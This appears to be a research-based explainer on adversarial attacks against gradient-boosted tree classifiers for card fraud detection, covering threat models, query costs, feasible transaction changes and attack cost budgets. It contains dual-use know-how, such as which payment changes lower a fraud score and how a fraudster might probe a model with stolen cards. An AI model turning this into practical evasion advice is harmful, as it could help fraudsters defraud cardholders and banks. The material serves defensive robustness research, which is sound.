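# Adversarial attacks on gradient-boosted tree classifiers in credit card fraud detection

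## How boosted trees score card transactions

Banks and payment firms use machine-learning classifiers for much of the work of telling unauthorised card payments from legitimate ones. Many of these classifiers are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common implementations. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model err. In card fraud, the attacker nearly always wants the model to score a fraudulent payment as legitimate. The incentive is large, as *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports worldwide card fraud losses of $33.41 billion in 2024.

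An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack instead tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) note in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that tree ensembles, like neural networks, are vulnerable to evasion. How much this matters to a bank depends on where the model sits in the chain of checks, what data it receives, and who reviews the result.

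### From request to decision

In a hypothetical payment, someone enters a card number at a foreign web shop and orders headphones for 480 euros, twenty minutes after the card's previous purchase. The card has no earlier payments in that country. The card issuer receives a request with only a few fields, such as the amount, the time, the merchant and the merchant's country. These fields of the transaction itself are called raw features.

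*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2017 paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, including a co-author at the payment company Worldline, describes the checks that follow. The first are conventional security checks on the PIN if the card has a chip, the number of attempts, the balance, the spending limit, and whether the issuer has already blocked the card. For an online payment, the answer must arrive within a few milliseconds. The next checks are blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. These rules use only the payment request, not the card's history, and they must be fast and rarely wrong because they refuse payments outright. The paper's made-up example is a rule that denies any internet purchase from an unsecured website.

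Once the headphones order gets through, the system retrieves the card's history and computes aggregated features from past transactions: the number of payments in the last 24 hours, the average weekly spend, the locations of recent purchases. A payment that looks ordinary by itself can be unusual for that cardholder. Systems also compute aggregates for the payment terminal (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, *FRAUD-RLA*, 2025). Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, used about 250 features that experts had designed for a production system, and Visa (2024) advertises more than 500 attributes and two years of account history. A fraudster can choose the amount of a payment but can't directly set the card's average weekly spend, which is much of why these systems are difficult to attack.

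The model turns all of this into a fraud score, but when it does so varies between systems. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, every payment that passes the blocking rules goes ahead, and the model scores it afterwards. According to *Credit card fraud detection system* in the Fraud Detection Handbook, this near-real-time step is meant to block the card before further frauds, so a high score would come too late to stop the headphone purchase. Visa scores a payment in about one millisecond while the payment is still being processed, and passes the score to the card issuer, which approves, declines or flags it. Evading the model therefore lets a fraudster complete a purchase in Visa's system, and keep using the card for longer in the one Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe.

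*ARMS* (2020) describes a common way to turn scores into decisions, in which a second set of rules reads both the score and the features, and each rule accepts, declines or raises an alert. Several rules can fire at once with contradictory actions, so the system ranks them by priority. These rules include the decision threshold, the fraud score above which the system flags a transaction. The choice of threshold depends heavily on staff time. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), a budget for false alarms sets the threshold, and the deployed system keeps re-estimating it from recent scores to keep false alarms on budget as traffic changes.

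People review very few transactions. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, according to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who therefore judge a detector by its alert precision, the share of frauds among the alerts that investigators can check. The investigators phone cardholders, label each alerted payment as genuine or fraudulent, and return the labels for retraining. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), alert systems also routinely send some randomly chosen transactions to manual review, whatever their score, to look for new kinds of fraud. Any other transaction counts as genuine if no cardholder disputes it within a set period, so a fraud that the model misses and nobody notices enters the training data as a legitimate payment. Lunghi and colleagues add that, unlike in image recognition, an altered transaction need not look natural to a person, because probably no person will look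 at it.

### What a boosted model adds up

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no conditions. Each internal node compares one feature with a split value, and the answer sends the transaction left or right until it lands in a leaf, which holds a number. A boosted model sends the transaction through every tree, adds up the leaf values, adds a constant base value, and gets the log-odds of fraud, here written F. The sigmoid function then converts F to a score between 0 and 1:

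score = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

An invented model with three trees of one split each is enough to show how this works. Its base log-odds are −2.0.

| Tree | Condition | Leaf value if true | Leaf value if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount above 200 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Less than an hour since the last payment | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| 3 | New merchant country | +0.8 | −0.5 |

The headphones order meets all three conditions. Its log-odds are −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.9, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.71. The system flags the order because its score is above the decision threshold of 0.2. A payment that meets none of the conditions has log-odds of −3.2 and a score of 0.04. Payments that meet one condition score at most 0.17, and those that meet two score at least 0.33, so at this threshold the model flags a payment if and only if it meets two or more conditions.

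The score changes in jumps and is flat between them. Amounts of 201 and 5,000 land in the same leaf and contribute the same value to the score, while lowering the amount from 201 to 200 reduces the log-odds by 1.6. Standard attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the model's output with respect to its input. Boosted trees give these attacks no slope to follow, so Zeng and colleagues test XGBoost with attacks that don't need gradients.

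Gradient boosting is named for how it trains its trees. The algorithm starts from the base value and computes a residual for every training transaction, which is the label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) minus the model's current probability. This residual is the negative gradient of the usual logarithmic loss. The algorithm then grows a small tree that groups transactions with similar residuals. Suppose every transaction has a score of −2.0, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.119, and one leaf collects ten transactions, four of them frauds. The residuals sum to 4 − 1.19 = 2.81. Dividing by the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten, which is 1.05, gives 2.67, and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks that to a leaf value of 0.27. (XGBoost also adds penalties that pull the values of sparse leaves towards zero.) The scores of the ten transactions rise from −2.0 to −1.73, and the algorithm uses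 the updated probabilities to compute the residuals for the next tree.

Real models use hundreds or thousands of trees. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) used 500 trees with up to seven splits on the way to a leaf. In the eBay paper *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an experimental detector with 2,219 boosted trees on 500 features. They blended its ranking with that of a random forest, a model that averages independently grown trees.

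### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

In the best-known public dataset of card payments, 492 of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent. A program that accepts every payment is 99.83 percent accurate on this data but catches no fraud. Accuracy is therefore close to useless here, and researchers have moved to measures that evaluate performance on the fraudulent transactions separately.

Recall is the share of frauds that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Melo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 1 percent because fraud teams keep this rate low to limit alerts. At that rate, their LightGBM model had a recall of 0.58.

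Even a 1 percent false positive rate produces many false alarms. If 2,000 of a million payments are frauds, a model with a recall of 0.58 catches 1,160 of them and, at that false positive rate, flags 9,980 legitimate payments, so roughly one alert in ten is a fraud. Melo and colleagues' data has a fraud rate of 1.2 percent, partly because they kept every card with a fraud on it but only 5 percent of the cards without fraud. At that fraud rate, with the same recall and false positive rate, about four alerts in ten would be frauds. Changing only the mix of frauds and legitimate payments changes precision a great deal but doesn't change recall at a fixed false positive rate.

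The same paper reports a partial AUC of 0.42 for the LightGBM model. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. Most of that area comes from false positive rates at which no bank would operate. The partial AUC includes only the area between false positive rates of 0 and 1 percent, divided by the largest area possible in that range, so it equals the average recall over the range.

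PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. A random ranking scores about the fraud rate (for example, 0.002), and a perfect one scores 1. In *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Han and Wu (2026) report a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier with almost the same AUC, 0.808 and 0.803, but PR-AUCs of 0.413 and 0.213. The linear classifier put far more legitimate payments near the top of its ranking, which lowered its PR-AUC but barely affected its AUC.

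Each model needs its own threshold. Thresholds are usually far below 0.5, because most payments worth reviewing are still more likely to be genuine than fraudulent. But giving fraud cases extra weight in training raises every score. Han and Wu allowed such weights when tuning their LightGBM model, and its best threshold was 0.65.

### The public datasets

Banks rarely release transactions, so the same few files turn up again and again in research on attacks.

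| Dataset | Rows | Positive cases | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULB/Kaggle | 284,807 | 0.172% fraud | European card payments, two days in 2013 |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% fraud | Online card payments over about six months |
| Sparkov | about 1.85 million | 0.52% fraud | Simulated card payments, 2019–2020 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 30% bad risks | Loan applications |

The European data come from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) and are usually named after their university, the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and the competition site Kaggle. For confidentiality, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the original columns with weighted mixtures of them. They left only time and amount unchanged, according to the description reproduced in *A credit card fraud detection project*. Outsiders can't tell what the other 28 columns mean, so they can't say whether a fraudster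 could produce a given change in them.

IEEE-CIS comes from the payment company Vesta. Most of its columns are also anonymised, though some, such as the amount and the card type, are readable. Results depend on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. Wu trained XGBoost on earlier payments, tested it on later ones, and got an average precision (a standard estimate of PR-AUC) of 0.548. Han and Wu split the rows at random and got 0.640. The two studies also prepared the data differently, so the split may not explain the whole gap. But a random split lets the model train on payments from the same weeks as the test set, which no bank can do.

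A program generated Sparkov's data, so all its fields are readable, including merchant category and the coordinates of cardholder and merchant. It is also much easier to classify. Wu's XGBoost reached an average precision of 0.930 on it, which reflects the simulator more than real fraud. Wu's experiments with removing features still show that raw and aggregated features can substitute for each other to a surprising degree. Average precision fell only to 0.907 without the amount column, and to 0.874 without the seven-day average and the ratio of the amount to it. Without any of the amount-derived features, it fell to 0.336.

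Each row of the German Credit dataset describes a loan applicant, with attributes such as the loan's purpose and duration and a label of good or bad credit risk. The dataset has no card payments, so a successful attack on it changes a loan application, and there is no card history that the change could affect.

### Why payment firms still use boosted trees

Qu and colleagues write that gradient-boosted trees dominate industrial fraud classification on tabular data, and they tested their method offline on one such model, a legacy production model at eBay. Most published comparisons on fraud data also favour boosted trees. On IEEE-CIS, Han and Wu measured a PR-AUC of 0.648 for LightGBM and 0.640 for XGBoost, against 0.598 for a random forest and 0.416 for TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. *FraudTransformer* (2025), which proposes a neural alternative, still calls boosted trees strong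 baselines with low latency and credits the hand-made behavioural features they use. Boosted trees are also fast on modest hardware, and Wu's models scored a payment in 3.3 to 4.5 microseconds on a laptop without a graphics card.

TabNet does not represent today's neural models well, however. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized tables, found that newer deep-learning models match or beat boosted trees, as do foundation models, which are pretrained and need no fitting to each new table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that, on tables of up to a million rows and 200 features, its foundation model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs was evaluating its own model, but the result is consistent with TabArena's findings, so accuracy alone is no longer a reliable reason to choose boosted trees.

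Scale is a better argument for boosted trees. Melo and colleagues used data on about 34 million online payments with about 250 features, well outside the range for which Prior Labs reports results. Speed is a weaker argument because Visa says its neural networks score transactions in one millisecond.

Changing a deployed model can be difficult. At eBay, later decisions depend on the model's scores and cut-offs, so a new model requires a new deployment. Retraining can also make the model worse, because the training data contains only payments that earlier filters approved. When Qu and colleagues retrained their experimental detector on newer data of this kind, its precision was lower than the original's at every cut-off they tested. They kept the original model unchanged and added correction rules on top. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, by contrast, describe a classifier that learns from fresh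 labels at the end of every day. Depending on how often a detector is updated, a weakness that a fraudster finds might last anywhere from hours to months.

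## What the attacker knows and can observe

How easily a fraudster could find such a weakness depends on what they already know about the detector and what they can learn from the bank's responses. Researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Two attacks with the same success rate can have very different threat models, and some published threat models assume knowledge or abilities that few people outside the bank's staff would have.

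### Five kinds of knowledge

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, divide the attacker's knowledge into five parts. They studied online bank transfers, not card payments, but the list works for both:

- the training data, which are the past transactions that the bank used to fit its model
- the feature construction, meaning which aggregated features the bank computes and over what periods
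- the learning algorithm, such as gradient boosting, and the loss that it minimises
- the parameters, which in boosted trees include the splits and the leaf values
- the victim's past transactions

The first four come from earlier work on attacking classifiers in general. Carminati and colleagues added the last because a fraud detector compares a payment with the customer's history. In the invented three-tree model, an attacker who had copied every split and leaf value still couldn't work out the score of the headphones order without knowing when the cardholder last paid and which countries they had paid in.

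The study combines the five parts into four settings.

| Setting | Training data | Feature construction | Algorithm and parameters | Victim's past transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grey-box | No, only older data | Yes | No | One month |
| Black-box with data | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Black-box | No, only older data or another bank's | No | No | One month |

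Carminati and colleagues' example of a white-box attacker is an intern at the bank who has collected everything. They admit that this is a strong assumption and use it as a worst case. In the other settings, the attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the target and submits only the transfers that the surrogate accepts. Extra knowledge made little difference to the results until the attacker knew everything.

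Even the attacker in the last row can see one month of the victim's history and make transfers in the victim's name. Carminati and colleagues assume that the attacker gains both abilities through phishing or a Trojan on the customer's device. A month of history is about 18 transfers for the average victim, enough to estimate many of the bank's features, whose longest fixed window is 30 days. In the FRAUD-RLA paper, Lunghi and colleagues object that gaining this access is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how many such attacks anyone could carry out. The access also doesn't reveal the payment terminal's history, which many card fraud detectors use.

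### What "black-box" leaves open

A black-box attack doesn't use the model's internals, but the term doesn't specify what information the attacker has. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that dividing attacks into white-box and black-box can mislead, because an attacker may know a model's structure but not its weights, or have some of the training data without knowing what kind of model the bank uses.

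In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker has the whole training set but doesn't know the model's architecture, much like Carminati's "black-box with data" setting. They argue that each layer of a system should be secure on its own, so a study of the model should assume that the data has leaked. Their main experiments attack an XGBoost model trained on the German Credit loan data, and the attack algorithms query the model freely while searching for adversarial examples.

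*Foe for Fraud* (2025) uses "black-box" for a transfer attack, in which inputs altered to fool one model are tried on another. The study alters fraudulent card transactions until a logistic regression classifies them as legitimate, then tests them on a random forest trained on the same dataset. The attacker cannot see the forest's internals but has, in effect, its training data.

Melo and colleagues keep the term for an attacker who sees only the system's decisions. They place their own attack in between because it also uses the model's fraud scores, which makes it score-based. Their target was the LightGBM model trained on real card payments. It's hard to see how a fraudster would get an issuer's scores, but Melo and colleagues were generating attacks to train a more robust model, and a defender has access to the scores.

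The attacker in FRAUD-RLA learns only whether the system accepts or declines each payment, which makes the attack decision-based. Lunghi and colleagues sort the features into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount, those the fraudster knows but can't change, such as some card details, and those the fraudster doesn't know, such as the card's history. The fraudster may also know how the bank constructs its features. No row of Carminati's table describes this attacker, because every row gives the attacker some of the victim's history. Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack only on random forests and neural networks, so they have no results for boosted trees.

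Lunghi and colleagues consider but set aside the security maxim that a designer should assume every secret will leak. They reason that a fraudster could hardly trick bank staff into revealing the model often enough to threaten the whole system. Cartella's assumption is better for finding out how badly a model can fail, while Lunghi's is better for estimating how much fraud to expect.

The headphones order, which scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.2, shows how much seeing scores helps a fraudster who can change only one thing at a time. Lowering the amount to 200 euros brings the score to 0.33, buying from a merchant in a familiar country brings it to 0.40, and waiting until an hour has passed brings it to 0.43. Each change alone still leads to a refusal, but any two together would get the payment accepted. A fraudster who sees scores learns that all three changes help and that lowering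 the amount helps most, while one who sees only decisions has no reason to think that any of them helped.

Zeng and colleagues included both kinds of attack in their benchmark, but their results for HopSkipJump, the decision-based one, are incomplete because it takes so much computation. There is therefore less evidence about the kind of access a fraudster is more likely to have.

### The price of a query

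Many black-box studies assume the attacker can query the classifier freely. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers in general, the attacker can submit any valid input and see the resulting label. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared such assumptions with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry, and concluded that research on black-box evasion assumes impractically many queries. The survey wasn't about fraud, but the assumption is probably less realistic for card fraud than for most applications, because every query is an attempted fraud.

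Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues point out that the attacker needs a stolen or cloned card for every series of trials, that these cards cost money, and that the bank may block them. Automatic checks also limit how often anyone can use the same card.

As an invented example, suppose a fraudster already knows that the three-tree model has a split on the amount, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 euros, and wants to find it to the nearest euro. Suppose also that the payment meets exactly one of the other two conditions, so the amount alone decides the outcome. The fraudster can find the split with ten payments by halving the range each time. If the split is at 200 euros, the system declines seven of the ten payments. If every decline blocks a card, the fraudster loses seven cards to find one split in a model of only three trees.

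Even this is too optimistic, because the other features change between trials. A second payment on the same card within an hour meets the model's second condition, so the first trial changes the result of the next. A new card avoids that but brings its own history, most of which the fraudster can't see. Repeated trials can also look suspicious. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, a paper from the payment company Ant International, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe switching cards after a decline and retrying at the same merchant within minutes as behaviour that often reveals risk. Their detector learns from such sequences.

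The answers an attacker gets are also unreliable. A decline may come from the balance check or a hand-written rule rather than the model. An approval may be no more informative, since investigators sometimes review a payment after it has gone through and only then block the card. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues call this delayed feedback. FRAUD-RLA leaves it out and gives the simulated fraudster a clear answer after every attempt, which many real fraudsters would not get.

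Retraining also makes older answers out of date, though how much this protects a bank depends on the attacker's speed. The 2023 paper argues that a limited supply of cards and delayed feedback slow the attacker enough for retraining to matter. But in FRAUD-RLA, Lunghi and colleagues write that the changes may come too slowly to stop a fast attack, though a pattern that once worked may fail after an update.

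A fraudster with enough cards could still query the model. The 2023 paper notes that a fraudster with an unlimited supply could use each card once and finish before the model changed much, but it does not say how many cards would make the threat realistic. FRAUD-RLA reports success over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 frauds. If an issuer declined half of the first 300 and blocked the card each time, the fraudster would have used up 150 cards by the 300th fraud.

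### Does an altered payment have to look normal?

Attackers who target image classifiers usually try to keep their changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers disagree about whether a fraudster needs to do the same.

Cartella and colleagues say yes, because investigators may inspect risky transactions and decide which ones go through. An alteration should therefore avoid the fields that investigators read. The paper builds this into the attack by giving each field a weight, which makes some changes more expensive than others:

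weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

Here h is 1 if investigators check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 0.5 and an importance of 0.8, a change has a weight of 0.9 if the field is checked and 0.1 if it isn't. The attack is therefore more likely to change fields that matter to the model and that investigators don't check.

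Cartella and colleagues report that, on the German Credit data with XGBoost as the target, the weighting reduced the number of altered fields that investigators would check from 592 to 214 for one attack algorithm and from 554 to 465 for another. But they had to assume which 10 of the 20 fields those were, and the count doesn't show whether an investigator would have noticed anything.

In FRAUD-RLA, Lunghi and colleagues argue that an attacker does not need to make a fraudulent payment look normal to a human reviewer, because probably nobody will inspect it. In their view, a payment that gets past the automatic checks has already succeeded, and trying to make it look normal only restricts the attacker. The volume of payments supports this argument. Carminati and colleagues assume that a bank has the staff to inspect about 1 percent of its transactions each month.

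Lunghi's argument mostly applies to evasion attempts that succeed, while Cartella's applies to those that fail and go to an investigator. Cartella and colleagues submitted 44 altered frauds to a production system, whose purpose they don't disclose, and it accepted six without human review. How those six would have looked to a person therefore made no difference. The researchers don't report what happened to the other 38 after the system scored them. If investigators had let one in ten of those through, the number of successes would have risen from six to about ten, so looking normal could matter a good deal to an attack that usually fails.

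In card fraud it probably matters less, because investigators can phone the cardholder, who will deny a purchase they didn't make even if it looks ordinary. A loan officer has more reason to rely on the application, so Cartella's argument suits their loan data better than card payments.

Lunghi's argument has gaps. Some alert systems send randomly chosen payments to review, and cardholders read their statements. It may also be easier to write a rule against a strange-looking fraud once someone has reported it. An altered card payment may not have to look normal to a person, but software can still reject it for unusual values. In the FRAUD-RLA experiments, a simple rule rejects any transaction with a feature among the most extreme 10 percent of values in the training data.

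### Evidence of real use

A model evader already has a working card and wants to know which payments the model will accept. Much of what the industry calls AI-driven payment fraud is not model evasion. PYMNTS's *When Fraud Becomes the Customer* (2026), a trade report produced with the payment technology company Paymentology, is about criminals who use AI to impersonate customers by faking faces, voices and ordinary behaviour. These deepfakes target identity checks. Phishing tricks victims into giving up their card details or passwords. In card testing, fraudsters make small payments to find out which stolen cards still work.

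Card testing and model probing could look much alike to a bank, which makes the available evidence hard to interpret. Han and colleagues describe the closest thing to documented evasion of a payment model, based on behaviour at Ant International. They treat the reuse and switching of cards and devices as signs of evasion, and also mention the slow build-up of routine activity. People who switch cards after a decline are plainly reacting to the system, but they can do this without an algorithm or any knowledge of how the model works.

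Cartella's six accepted frauds are better evidence that a deployed detector can fail in this way, but researchers produced them, not criminals. Carminati and colleagues write that their own attack would be hard to use in practice, because banks guard their data closely and the attacker runs a high risk of detection and prosecution. In FRAUD-RLA, Lunghi and colleagues say that their attack is no immediate threat to any real system. They also cite earlier work suggesting that most fraudsters ignore how the cardholder behaved before the first fraud on a stolen card. Grosse and colleagues note reports of real-world evasion attacks on AI systems, but they don't link them to card fraud.

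None of these studies presents a confirmed case of criminals running an evasion algorithm against a card issuer's model, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A bank that discovers a missed fraud usually can't tell whether the fraudster used an algorithm, guessed well or got lucky. Institutions also have good reasons to keep such cases secret. Cartella and colleagues withheld almost everything about their production test, citing confidentiality and the economic danger of revealing a system's weaknesses.

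## Which changes to a transaction are possible

Even a fraudster with a complete copy of the model could change its inputs only by making payments. An attack algorithm, however, edits a row of numbers directly and can put any value in any column, so researchers have to restrict it to rows that a real payment could produce.

A change to a transaction is feasible if it leaves a valid record and the attacker is able to make it. Raising a card's average weekly spend from 90 to 450 euros would leave a valid record, since many cardholders spend that much, but a fraudster can't rewrite the cardholder's past purchases. A fraudster can control the price of a new order, but setting it to −50 euros would make the record invalid because no purchase has a negative price.

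Many studies enforce only some of the limits on how an attacker can change a record. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models, most of them outside finance. Of these, 38 enforced the type or range of each field, 33 kept some features fixed, and 28 enforced relations between fields. Only 13 did all three.

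### Keeping the record valid

The simplest validity constraints apply to one field at a time. A count of payments must be a whole number, a yes-or-no field must be 0 or 1, and an amount can't be negative.

Categories are harder because many models receive them as one-hot columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An algorithm that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce a card that is 0.45 Visa, 0.35 Mastercard and 0.20 American Express. If the trees split each column at 0.5, they treat the card as belonging to no network, and the payment may get a low score only for that reason. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports the same problem on network-traffic data, where an unconstrained HopSkipJump attack put values in every column of a category at once.

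Other constraints link several fields. In the Lending Club loan data that Zeng and colleagues use, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Some fields depend on each other, so an attack that changes one may have to change others too. For example, a loan of 10,000 euros over 36 months at 1 percent a month has an instalment of 332 euros. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,000 euros, the instalment has to fall to 299 euros, so Zeng and colleagues recalculate it after every step of the attack. Card data has similar links. Melo and colleagues note that the results of security-code checks may be distributed differently for different card issuers, so when their attack switches to another card, it copies all the card fields from one real card in the data. It also changes latitude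 and longitude together, so that no purchase is located in the ocean.

Cartella and colleagues correct each value according to its type:

| Type of field | Correction to a value x |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0 if x is at most 0.5, otherwise 1 |
| Whole number | Round to the nearest whole number |
| Non-negative whole number | Round, or use 0 if x is negative |
| Non-negative decimal | Use 0 if x is negative, otherwise keep x |
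| One-hot category | 1 in the column with the largest value, 0 in the others |

They apply these corrections every time the algorithm alters a candidate, so the mixed card above becomes a Visa card immediately. If its low score depended on the mixture, the algorithm can keep searching. If they corrected only the final result, an apparent success could become a failure after the search had ended.

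On the German Credit loan data, with XGBoost as the target, the corrections reduced the share of invalid values to zero for all three attacks. The share had been 87.0 percent for HopSkipJump, 47.6 percent for Boundary, another decision-based attack, and 1.6 percent for ZOO, which uses the model's scores. The corrections seem to need little extra computation, since *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* found that constraints added little to the running time.

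But a share of zero means only that every value has the right type. Apart from the one-hot groups, the corrections treat each field separately, so they would let through a loan whose instalment didn't match its amount.

### Choosing the editable features

Cartella and colleagues give the attack algorithm a vector that marks each feature the applicant can change with a 1 and every other feature with a 0. Features marked 0 keep their original values. On the German Credit data, they fixed the applicant's credit history, age, personal status and sex, and other debtors or guarantors.

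Choosing which fields an attacker can edit is partly guesswork. Cartella and colleagues left the status of the applicant's checking account editable, and in one of their examples, changing only that field got the loan accepted. A lender that also holds the account would know its true status. Cartella and colleagues acknowledge that other systems would need different settings.

Carminati and colleagues are much stricter about bank transfers. Their attacker fully controls only the amount and the time. Every fraudulent transfer has to go to an account that the victim has never paid before, and each has a new session identifier. Lunghi and colleagues likewise let their attack choose values only for the features that the fraudster controls.

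Whether an attacker can change a feature can matter as much as whether the new value is valid. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network on IEEE-CIS. Keeping the categories valid during the attack raised the average number of valid evasions from 0 to about 94, but also holding constant the features that an attacker can't change cut it to about 4.

### Why aggregated features are different

A fraudster can influence aggregated features indirectly, by making payments or waiting, so these features are hard to classify as either editable or non-editable.

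Melo and colleagues give the example of changing a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. An algorithm that edits the model's inputs can do this in a single step, but a fraudster needs seven more payments to fall within the same 24 hours. The detector could also score each of those payments, and they would change the card's 24-hour total, the time since its last payment, and the payment counts of the merchants involved.

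Some combinations of aggregates match no possible payment history, even when each value is valid alone. In Melo and colleagues' data, counts and totals include the current payment, so a card with a 24-hour count of 1 must have a 24-hour total equal to the current amount. An algorithm could still generate an impossible combination, such as a count of 1, a total of 900 euros and an amount of 50 euros.

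An attacker who found a set of aggregates that fooled the classifier would still have to find a transaction that produced them, and there may not be one. Carminati and colleagues consider this the main practical obstacle to using standard attack algorithms on a bank, so they tested those algorithms only for an insider who could put aggregated records directly into the bank's system.

Marking every aggregate as non-editable also produces impossible records. If the fraudster buys headphones for 200 euros instead of 480, the card's 24-hour total has to fall by 280 euros. The result of an attack that keeps the total fixed may be too high or too low, depending on how the model uses the total.

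### Carrying a raw change through to the aggregates

A sounder method is to change the raw transaction and then recompute everything that depends on it. Carminati and colleagues generate possible raw transfers, combine each with the victim's past transfers, and then give the result to a surrogate model.

The algorithm tries only times just after each past transfer and just after that transfer leaves a time window, because counts and totals change at those points. The windows are one hour, one day, seven days and one month. If the victim made a transfer at 14:00 on Monday, the one-day window gives two times to try, just after 14:00 on Monday and just after 14:00 on Tuesday.

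Melo and colleagues had to do this for a far larger card dataset, and repeatedly while training their model. Their procedure changes the fields that don't affect the time windows, then the time, then the amount, and finally resets the card's history if the attacker has changed cards. It updates the affected aggregates along the way.

Some features can be updated exactly when the attacker changes a payment. Suppose payments on a card total 1,200 euros in the last hour, including the current payment of 100 euros. If the attacker lowers that payment to 50 euros, the new total is 1,200 − 100 + 50 = 1,150 euros. Ratios and similar features can then be recomputed from the new values. If the attacker changes cards, the payment count returns to 1.

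Changing the time is harder because different payments may fall inside the window. Recomputing every aggregate exactly would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate them in two ways. In large groups, such as all payments to a big online shop in the last month, one payment barely changes the aggregates, so they use a table of each aggregate's average value in every hour. If the attack moves a payment from 10:00 to 15:00, it uses the average for 15:00.

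The timing of a transaction matters a great deal to the aggregates for a single card with a handful of payments. For these small groups, Melo and colleagues trained LightGBM regression models to predict the aggregates from the original transaction and the size of the time shift. To create the training data, they moved real transactions forwards or backwards by between a minute and a week and computed the resulting aggregates exactly.

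The estimates were good for some aggregates and poor for others. Melo and colleagues removed the poorly estimated aggregates from the fraud detector and report no significant loss of performance on unaltered data. This made the experiment more reliable but changed the detector being attacked. A bank's detector that kept those aggregates might be easier or harder to evade, and the experiment can't show which. Attacks that included time shifts took about four times as long to run.

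### What a change costs

Feasible changes can still differ greatly in difficulty. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts about the relative difficulty of each change and assigned costs on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2 percent to five times the original | up to 26 |
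| Card reset: a new card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Card switch: a new card with different details | 49 |

The total cost of the attack's changes must stay within its budget. A budget of 30 rules out both kinds of card change, so the fraudster must keep the card's existing history. It also rules out combining the largest change in time with the largest change in amount, which would cost 44. Changing the network details and the location and moving the payment by a week costs 25, which leaves 5 for changing the amount. A budget of 65, which Melo and colleagues also used, allows a card switch with 16 left over.

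The cost of changing the time or amount grows logarithmically. If it reaches its maximum when the time shifts by one week or the amount is cut to 2 percent of the original, lowering the headphones order from 480 to 200 euros costs 5.8 and waiting another 40 minutes costs 13.1. Together they cost 18.9, which is within a budget of 30. In the invented three-tree model, the order would then meet only one condition, the new merchant country, and its score would fall from 0.71 to 0.13, below the threshold of 0.2.

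The time costs are rather odd, however, because the formula measures the shift in milliseconds. Moving a payment by one second already costs about 6, a third of the cost of moving it by a week. The card costs are also debatable. Melo and colleagues themselves say that fraudsters often have several stolen cards, and a fraudster with many cards might prefer using a new one to waiting a week. Melo and colleagues describe their costs as well motivated but illustrative, and a different set would change which attacks fit the budget.

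### Distance is a poor measure of cost

Most attack algorithms come from research on images, where a mathematical distance usually limits how much an attacker can change the input. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change in any one column. Of the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used a distance of this kind as an attack objective. They suggest that researchers kept these distances because the distances suit existing algorithms and no standard alternative exists.

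Keeping the distance small suits attacks on images, which should go unnoticed, but distance is a poor measure of how difficult a transaction is to change. Cartella and colleagues point out that L2 can allow a very large change to one feature, while L-infinity favours small changes to many features. A fraudster might well prefer one large change to many small ones.

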